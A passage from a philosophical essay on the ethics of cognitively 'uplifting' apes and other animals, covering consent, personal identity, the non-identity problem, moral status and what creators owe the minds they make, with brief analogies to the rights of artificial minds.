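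Wesley J. Smith, an American lawyer and commentator on bioethics, opposes uplift for nearly the opposite reason. He believes in human exceptionalism, the view that humans have a moral standing that no other animal shares. In *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution*, published in First Things, he says that transhumanists favour uplift "if only to shatter human exceptionalism", and that humans lack the wisdom to direct evolution. Smith (2011) also welcomes the idea of regulating the research that the Academy examined, but expects the rules to be weak because many scientists and bioethicists don't consider the line between humans and animals sacrosanct. He wants international laws that draw the line firmly.

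Smith opposes uplift because it threatens human superiority, while Hauskeller opposes it because it affirms that superiority. Both have a point, since uplift treats human abilities as the best ones to have but denies that belonging to the human species matters in itself. Anyone who accepts Smith's view has a reason to reject uplift even if apes would benefit. In *More comments re* (2006), a blog post on uplift and the species barrier, Dvorsky replies that we rightly include severely disabled humans despite what they cannot do. Smith could answer that they belong to a special kind whatever their abilities, but he would then have to explain why that kind matters apart from what its members can usually do. Hauskeller and Raven don't need to explain this, because their objections rest on the value of the animals' own lives.

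### The Americas and the Nukak

Five years before Raven compared uplift with empire, Dvorsky had called the European colonisation of the Americas a striking example of cultural uplift. He acknowledges that it was traumatic, that Europeans forced some native people into schools and into Christianity, and that native culture suffered badly. But he thinks such mixing of cultures was largely unavoidable, and asks whether a modern society could do it with more care. He also describes virtually all meetings between "primitive" and "more advanced" cultures as precursors of biological uplift.

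Dvorsky's comparison with the colonisation of the Americas is poor history. He describes the peoples of the Americas as a "Stone Age culture", though the Aztecs and Incas ruled large states with great cities, and he doesn't mention the epidemics that killed a huge part of the population. The comparison also repeats an old insult, since colonisers justified their rule by falsely claiming that native people had lesser minds. Nothing about native people's biology needed to change. If anything, the episode shows how confidently a powerful group can mistake domination for help.

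His second example is more interesting because the people involved could speak for themselves. In May 2006 nearly 80 Nukak, members of a nomadic people in the Colombian Amazon, walked out of the forest and asked to "join the White Family". One man laughed when asked whether he was sad to leave. The Nukak liked the pots, matches, soap, rice and eggs, and a young mother said that walking in the jungle hurt her feet. Dvorsky takes this as evidence against the romantic idea that people would prefer a tribal life given the choice. He adds that it was too soon to know whether the move was a success.

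The Nukak came into regular contact with outsiders only in 1988, and disease soon killed a large part of them. Coca growers and armed groups moved into their territory, and the fighting drove many families out. Years after 2006, displaced Nukak were still living in poor settlements around San José del Guaviare, and some had tried to go back to the forest.

This weakens Dvorsky's argument a good deal. The Nukak who left were not choosing between an undisturbed life in the forest and a comfortable life in town, and what they said soon after arriving could not show how they would feel later. Their position was closer to that of Kafka's ape than to that of people freely choosing modern life. Their pleasure in soap and cooking pots may have been real, but people can take up new tools without having their minds altered. They can also complain, bargain or leave, which an ape facing a brain graft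 is much less able to do.

### Consent

Dvorsky accepts that nobody could explain uplift to an ape well enough to obtain its informed consent. He compares the ape to an unborn or young child, for whom others have to decide, and uses the original position to work out what the ape would choose. He argues that anyone who might turn out to be an ape would want uplift to be available, so humanity "can assume that it has the consent of sapient nonhumans".

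But a choice that someone would make in imaginary circumstances isn't consent. Consent is an act by a particular individual that gives others a permission they didn't have before. Doctors treating an unconscious patient also have to guess what she would say, but they can draw on what they know of her wishes, which the veil of ignorance hides. Dvorsky also imagines the animal taking part as "a free and rational decision-making agent", so the ape in his thought experiment already has the kind of mind that uplift would give it.

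Even if the imaginary choice counts, it may not support Dvorsky's argument. People behind the veil might well want society to pay for an operation that cures blindness, but they would surely also want blind adults to be free to refuse it. By the same reasoning, they would want uplift to be offered rather than imposed, and an ape can't accept or refuse an offer it doesn't understand.

The comparison with children is more promising, because parents do make decisions for them. Raven's second post first appeared on Futurismic's *Uplift ethics, round two*, where a reader asked how his principle could allow anyone to educate children before they are old enough to choose. Raven answered that we know roughly how a child's mind will work in adulthood, whereas an ape's mind is unknowable to us. But if we knew nothing about apes' minds, we couldn't tell that a caged ape was suffering, and Raven couldn't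 recommend the forest either.

The comparison with raising a child fails because someone has to make decisions for a child. She will become an adult whatever her parents do, and teaching her nothing would harm that adult. A young chimpanzee can become a healthy adult without any human decision about its brain. Parents also usually act for interests that the child has or will soon have anyway, whereas uplift would create many of the interests it then satisfied. Most people would let parents approve an experimental drug for a dying child, but not a dangerous experiment to make a healthy child cleverer.

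This also explains why the lack of consent doesn't rule out everything we do to animals. A gorilla can't consent to a vaccine, but it already has an interest in staying well. Enhancements that protect such interests are much easier to defend than uplift.

Dvorsky also proposes uplifting a few individuals, who could act as spokespersons for their species and tell us whether the change was desirable. This would give us real testimony, but only after the animals providing it had already been changed. Their testimony would also be hard to interpret. Raven jokes that a well-fed dog chasing a stick would agree that everyone would prefer to be a dog. An uplifted ape would likewise judge with preferences that uplift had given it, and might value conversation simply because it had become a creature that enjoys it.

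The method of uplift also matters. If researchers edited an embryo's genes, as they did in Kunming, the resulting ape would never have lived as an ordinary ape and could not compare the two lives. Only an animal uplifted later in life could remember both. Dvorsky relies on such memories when he answers the worry that uplift would destroy an animal's former self. Even then, the ape's approval would be weak evidence for uplift, because its new values would favour its new life. Regret would be stronger evidence against it, because the ape would be rejecting the mind it was using to judge. A trial could therefore give us a good reason to stop, but it could hardly justify continuing.

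The proposal closest to real consent comes from the blogger Kyle Munkittrick, who hoped that uplift would use the same technology as human cognitive enhancement and leave animals' genes alone. Raven agreed that this could change matters if the tools were harmless and voluntary, and imagined leaving "brain-booster headsets" where apes could find them. An ape that took one off and never picked it up again would have refused. Repeated use would be weaker evidence of consent, since animals also return to addictive drugs, but the ape could at least stop.

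### The animals already in laboratories

Such headsets would have to be tested before anyone left them in a forest. Arianna Ferrari, in her chapter of *Inquiring into Animal Enhancement* (Bateman, Allouche and colleagues, 2015), accuses advocates of ignoring the experiments that their proposals require. Genetic engineering uses many animals to produce a few modified ones, and its effects on them are often harmful and hard to predict. Ferrari says that talk of our duties to animals sounds "at best ridiculous and at worst hypocritical" from people who ignore this. She notes that Chan mentions animal experiments without treating them as a problem, and that Savulescu openly favours creating genetically engineered animals for enhancement research.

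Ferrari describes the whole project as a strong form of "human-centred paternalism" that treats nature as a last frontier for humans to colonise. According to Gayozzo, she objects to the assumption that humans know what is best for animals, though she doesn't think all paternalism is bad. She also points out that debates about enhancing humans consider only human interests, while advocates of enhancing animals count human interests alongside the animal's own. A scheme that also serves the people in charge deserves more suspicion than ordinary paternalism, which at least claims to act for the good of the one it overrules.

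Her charge of silence is slightly overstated. Dvorsky wants the law to ensure that uplift takes place under "safe, monitored and humane conditions", and Hughes worries about the suffering that experiments could cause. But Hughes thinks the risk may be worth taking. First Things quotes him as saying that it "slightly improves the ethical calculus" if research may eventually enable apes to reason and argue for themselves. The improvement is slight because most of the apes that gained these abilities would not be the ones that researchers had harmed.

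Fenton (2010), in *Interrogating the Boundary of Human-Level and T Moral Status*, raises an objection about priorities. The bioethicist John Basl worried that researchers might enhance an animal's mind, and so raise its moral status, without noticing, because the animal couldn't tell them. Fenton replies that chimpanzees already communicate a great deal. They plan, make tools, form alliances and enforce rules in their groups, yet researchers have used them in invasive experiments that nobody would perform on humans. Fenton finds it very odd to worry about enhanced animals that don't exist while overlooking the basic interests of existing animals.

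Advocates can fairly say that people can care about both. Dvorsky does, and according to Hauskeller, the programme he led at IEET defends the right of nonhuman persons to be free from confinement, torture and experimentation. But if great apes already have a right not to be experimented on, it is hard to see how anyone could run the first trials of the uplift he proposes. He could make an exception for research that aims to benefit the apes taking part, as medicine does for children. The earliest trials would be unlikely to qualify, because researchers would mainly be learning what goes wrong.

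## Whether uplift benefits an animal or creates someone new

Even if uplift were safe, it would be unclear whether it benefited the ape. Medicine helps a patient because the person who recovers is the person who was ill. Uplift might instead replace the ape with a new, more intelligent animal, in which case the original ape would not have benefited.

### The ape that remembers

Dvorsky grants that an uplifted animal "will barely resemble its former self" and will in effect be a new person. But he says that as long as its memories carry over, it will keep a sense of being one continuing self, much as an adult does when she thinks about her childhood.

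Uplift could create a "new person" in two senses. An ape that was not a person, in the philosophers' sense, might become one, as Tooley thinks every human child does, while remaining the same animal. Or the original ape might cease to exist and someone else begin to live in its body. Only the second would undermine the claim to have helped the ape, and Dvorsky relies on memory to rule it out. Memory is a poor test, because nobody remembers having been a newborn. McMahan's more plausible test is that an individual continues to exist as long as enough of its brain goes on supporting consciousness. By that standard, an adult ape whose brain changed gradually would probably survive uplift, even if it forgot its earlier life.

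But an animal could survive uplift without benefiting from it. McMahan also argues that a creature's present stake in its future depends on how closely its present mind is linked to its future mind through memory, character and plans. He uses this to explain why death is less bad for a newborn than for a young adult, although the newborn loses more years. Likewise, an ape that would barely resemble its uplifted self would have only a weak stake in that self's conversations, and a much stronger one in its companions and next week's food. This is easy to miss when uplift is compared to childhood, because a child changes slowly.

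The more uplift transforms an ape, the weaker the reason to do it for that ape's sake. Dvorsky expects human and animal minds to converge eventually in "postbiological" forms, in which our biological heritage matters about as much as the reptilian part of the brain does now. That might be a good future, but it is hard to describe so large a change as being for the chimpanzee's sake.

### Embryos and the non-identity problem

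The Kunming researchers worked on embryos, and so would anyone who followed Brin's method. An ape made this way has no former self that uplift could replace or benefit.

If researchers edited an embryo that would otherwise have grown into an ordinary ape, the same animal would plausibly exist either way, and one could ask which life was better for it. But laboratories usually create embryos for the purpose, and a breeding programme chooses the parents in every generation. Both affect which egg and sperm combine, and a different egg or sperm produces a different animal. Most uplifted apes would therefore never have existed without the programme, so uplift could not have given them better lives than they would otherwise have had.

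Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Human Brain Organoid Transplantation* (Erler 2024) gives the example of parents who knowingly have a child with spina bifida when they could easily have avoided it. Many people think these parents act wrongly. But if avoiding it meant conceiving a different child, the child with spina bifida could not have had a healthier life. If that child's life is worth living, it is hard to say whom the parents harmed.

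The problem weakens both sides of the debate over uplift. Critics can't easily say that the edited ape was harmed, provided its life is worth living, and advocates can't say that it was helped. This is a particular problem for Dvorsky and Campos Serena, who want to compensate animals for bad luck in the natural lottery, because engineering an embryo doesn't help the chimpanzees already alive who had that bad luck.

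Advocates could appeal to a principle that Parfit proposed for such cases: if the same number of individuals will live whatever we choose, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. If a reserve's next hundred chimpanzees could be either ordinary or uplifted, and the uplifted ones would have better lives, the principle favours uplift, even though no chimpanzee would be made better off. The principle also explains what the parents did wrong, which is a reason to accept it.

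But this is a reason to prefer one population to another, and it gives no ape a claim to be uplifted. It would equally favour replacing the chimpanzees with another species that lived more happily on the same land. Few people who care about chimpanzees would accept that, and those who reject it need another reason to uplift the next generation.

### Douglas's pigs

An adult ape that remained the same individual after uplift might benefit from its higher moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) considers McMahan's Superchimp, which has the mental powers of a ten-year-old child, and finds it intuitive that the animal should have the child's full moral status. In *Is Moral Status Good for You?*, a talk that the University of Oxford recorded in June 2019, Thomas Douglas asks whether higher moral status benefits the individual who gains it. He limits the question to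 changes that leave the same individual in existence.

Douglas treats moral status as a measure of how strong and robust a being's basic moral rights are. An obvious reason to want more of it is protection. A legal right to run one's own life is worth having because it makes interference less likely. If a government abolished the right, its citizens would be worse off because they would still want to run their own lives.

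Douglas argues that if having a certain kind of interest is enough to give a being a moral right, nobody can remove the right and leave the interest behind. The useful comparison is therefore between having both and having neither, which he illustrates with two imaginary pigs. One is enhanced so that it can enjoy the beauty of nature. It gains an interest in being near natural beauty, and perhaps a right not to be deprived of it. The other gains the capacity to feel humiliated, with no new pleasure to offset it, and perhaps a right not to be humiliated.

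The pig that can enjoy nature is better off in at least one way, because it now has some chance of a pleasure it could not have had before. The pig that can feel humiliation is worse off, despite its new right, because it previously could not suffer that harm. In both cases, the new capacity matters, not the right itself. The right makes the pleasure a little more likely or the humiliation a little less likely, but it is not a separate benefit. Brin's neo-chimpanzees resemble both pigs, since they have gained speech but also feel ashamed when fear makes them lose it.

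Higher status might even be bad for the being that has it. Douglas thinks that a violation of one's rights may be a harm in itself, on top of any pain it causes. Many people would rather suffer pain from a natural accident than the same pain inflicted deliberately. If that is because the violation is a further harm, a being with more rights is open to more harm. Douglas imagines giving all pigs something like a person's right to self-determination while farmers keep treating them exactly as they do now. It seems clear that these pigs would be worse off than ordinary ones.

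Douglas admits that this is not the only explanation. Pigs that could plan their own lives would presumably be more frustrated in a crate, and that frustration may be the only harm. He is also unsure how bad the violation would be, since most people mind pain much more than the violation of their right not to suffer it. Still, he tentatively concludes that a rise in moral status counts against an enhancement in terms of the animal's own welfare, though a valuable new capacity could outweigh it. Even if he is wrong, an animal with greater capacities needs better treatment, and uplift without that treatment could leave it worse off than before.

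Douglas finds little reason to think that full moral status is good in itself. He imagines discovering that chimpanzees had it all along, in a world where people would treat them as having it either way, and doesn't find himself feeling glad for them. He considers self-respect as a possible benefit but sets it aside, partly because only extremely enhanced animals could recognise their own status. That reason doesn't apply to uplift, which proposes extreme enhancement. His other doubt is more damaging. Wrongly believing that one matters less than others is plainly bad, but it is less clear that correctly believing that one matters brings any benefit beyond avoiding that mistake, which ordinary chimpanzees presumably don't make anyway.

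The published chapter, *Is Moral Status Good for You?* (2021), adds recognition to the possible benefits. On this view, having moral status means being recognised in a way that is good for the one recognised. This might matter a great deal to an uplifted ape living among humans. But recognition has to come from others, and humans could change their attitude to apes without uplifting them.

In *Chimeras, Superchimps and Post-persons*, a talk the University of Oxford recorded at the same conference, Sarah Chan (2020) favours the view that every being with morally significant interests has the same basic status, which is a right to have those interests considered. What we owe each being then depends on its interests. If that is correct, she says, talk of enhancing moral status perhaps makes no sense. Someone who buys a bicycle, for example, gains an interest in having a pump but doesn't rise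 in moral status.

Chan's view is close to Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, and it implies that uplift would not give an animal's interests more weight. An uplifted ape's toothache would count for no more than an ordinary ape's equally bad toothache. The uplifted ape would have more interests, such as an interest in education or in a say over its own future, and some of these would take many resources to satisfy. Douglas's pigs present no difficulty for Chan, because their fortunes depend on what they can enjoy and suffer. But on her view apes already matter, so advocates would have to give up the hope that uplift will make them matter.

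### Whether researchers can set the question aside

In its 2021 guidelines on mixing human cells into animals, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) took roughly the position that no laboratory could change an animal this much, which would make these arguments less pressing. It exempted transplants into animals after birth from specialised ethical review and left them to ordinary animal research committees. It advised researchers to watch for unusual behaviour, including signs of human-like cognition, to protect the animals' welfare, but did not tell them to stop if they found it. It also warned scientists that talk of human-like abilities risks "sowing doubts about the legitimate nature of such research".

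The society's case rested on more than its forecast for the next five to ten years. Insoo Hyun, first author on the paper explaining the guidelines, had argued in *What’s Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?* (2016) that only human-like self-consciousness might raise an animal's status enough to rule out research on it. He meant having beliefs about one's own experiences and caring about oneself as someone who persists through time. Even a fully human brain needs years of attentive upbringing to develop such self-consciousness, and laboratory animals get no such upbringing. Hyun also called it "anthropocentric arrogance" to assume that human cells would improve an animal's mind. The society's paper added that a human brain in the body of a pig or monkey would not develop a normal human mind.

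Koplin replied in 2022 that this standard excludes too many humans. Newborns don't meet it, and neither do children so badly neglected that they never learn language. If a lack of upbringing made it acceptable to experiment on an animal, it would seem to make it acceptable to experiment on these children too. He also doubts that a mind like ours requires a typical human brain. Doctors reported in 2007 that a 44-year-old civil servant had less than half the usual brain volume but otherwise normal neurological development.

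In 2024 Erler also argued that the society's committee is inconsistent, because it accepts the ban on invasive research on great apes even though great apes don't meet Hyun's standard either. Anyone who accepts the ban, on this argument, should worry about a monkey that reaches the level of an ape, long before it reaches the level of a human. Erler calls this change "chimpanzification". The threshold is much the same as Baldwin's Great Ape Test, and it draws on the philosopher David DeGrazia's description of great apes as "borderline persons".

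Hyun pointed out that only 73 of 163 chimpanzees in one review recognised themselves in a mirror. Erler answers that if the mirror test is good evidence of self-awareness, the chimpanzees that pass are self-aware even if others fail. Some rhesus monkeys also seem to pass after training with mirrors, so the threshold may be closer than the guidelines suggest.

Current experiments partly support the society on timing. Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals*, discuss transplants of brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In one experiment, the human tissue grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere of a rat's brain and joined its circuits, but the researchers saw no enhancement. In the first such experiment, mice did worse on tests of spatial memory after the operation. Erler himself thinks rodents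 are unlikely to reach his threshold soon.

The society may well be right about the next few years, but Koplin and Erler have the stronger argument on the principle. Hyun's point about upbringing also offers no reassurance about deliberate uplift, because people trying to uplift an ape would educate it, as Kanzi's trainers did with him, whereas a laboratory rat gets no education.

### What makers owe the minds they make

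Erler thinks that if a laboratory animal reached the threshold by accident, researchers would have to stop experimenting on it and let it live, preferably in a sanctuary. But the animal might not fit in with unenhanced members of its species. It might also be prone to illness, because researchers who transplant human tissue use animals with defective immune systems to prevent rejection.

The worry that altered animals would lack company predates organoids. Marilyn Coors and colleagues argued in 2010 against putting specifically human genes into apes, because apes were more likely than other animals to suffer as a result. One of them, Jacqueline Glover, later asked where such apes would live and what they would do. An advocate can answer that humans should uplift a whole group, so that its members have one another. But Dvorsky wants to begin with a few individuals, and a smaller group would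 be lonelier. Even a large first generation would have no elders with similar minds.

Erler considers whether someone who deliberately creates an animal owes it more than a life barely worth living. Those who reject this higher standard can appeal to the non-identity problem and argue that the animal has no complaint, because it might never have existed without the procedure. Erler leaves the exact standard open, but he advises researchers not to proceed if there is a real possibility that the animal would have full moral status and they can't show that it would live well enough. The higher standard seems right to me for new embryos, because deciding not to create an ape deprives nobody of anything.

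Dvorsky would ban the creation of what he calls "happy slaves", animals engineered for manual labour, dangerous jobs or sex work and made unable to notice that the work is degrading. He would outlaw any change that deliberately leaves a sentient creature incapable of taking part in society, because he thinks uplift should create "equal social partners". The ban is attractive, but harm alone can't justify it, because a happy slave might enjoy its life and have had no other life open to it.

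The ban would also be hard to apply to Clarke's superchimps if their makers could have given them speech but stopped at housework. The superchimps would have gained abilities that ordinary chimpanzees lack, but they would have been held below what their makers could have given them. Dvorsky condemns "preconceived and preconditioned existences", which would cover the superchimps but might also cover uplift itself, since someone has to decide what kind of mind the animal will have.

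Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza offer a better account of what is wrong with happy slaves in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), although their subject is artificial minds. One of their examples is the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which was bred to want to be eaten and cheerfully recommends parts of itself to diners. The cow's consent does not excuse the people who designed it to consent. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that an artificial mind with human-level moral status should be able to appreciate its own worth and question the values its makers gave it. Applied to uplift, this would forbid breeding for docility or gratitude. It would also require makers to leave an uplifted ape able to conclude that uplift was a mistake.

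Brin's galactic patrons demand long service from their clients as gratitude, claiming that clients owe them everything, including their minds. But people normally incur a debt by accepting something, and nobody can accept an offer to be created. The patrons also chose to take on the burden of uplift, usually with their own rank in mind. Clients born thousands of years later never dealt with the original patrons.

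In an earlier paper, *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the same claim about machines. They imagine someone who builds a robot with a human-like mind, later decides to scrap it to save on upkeep, and tells it to be grateful for the time it had. A parent could not excuse killing a child that way. They think makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers, because makers are responsible for their creations' existence and much of their character. Brin's humans come closer to meeting this obligation than other patrons do, but they still decide which of their clients may breed.

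Uplifting an adult ape differs from building an artificial mind in an important way, because the ape already exists and has companions, habits and interests, all of which it might lose. The people who uplifted it would owe it what they owe any new mind, and would also be responsible for disrupting the life it already had. Embryo editing is closer to building a machine, but the eggs still come from living females, and other females carry the pregnancies.
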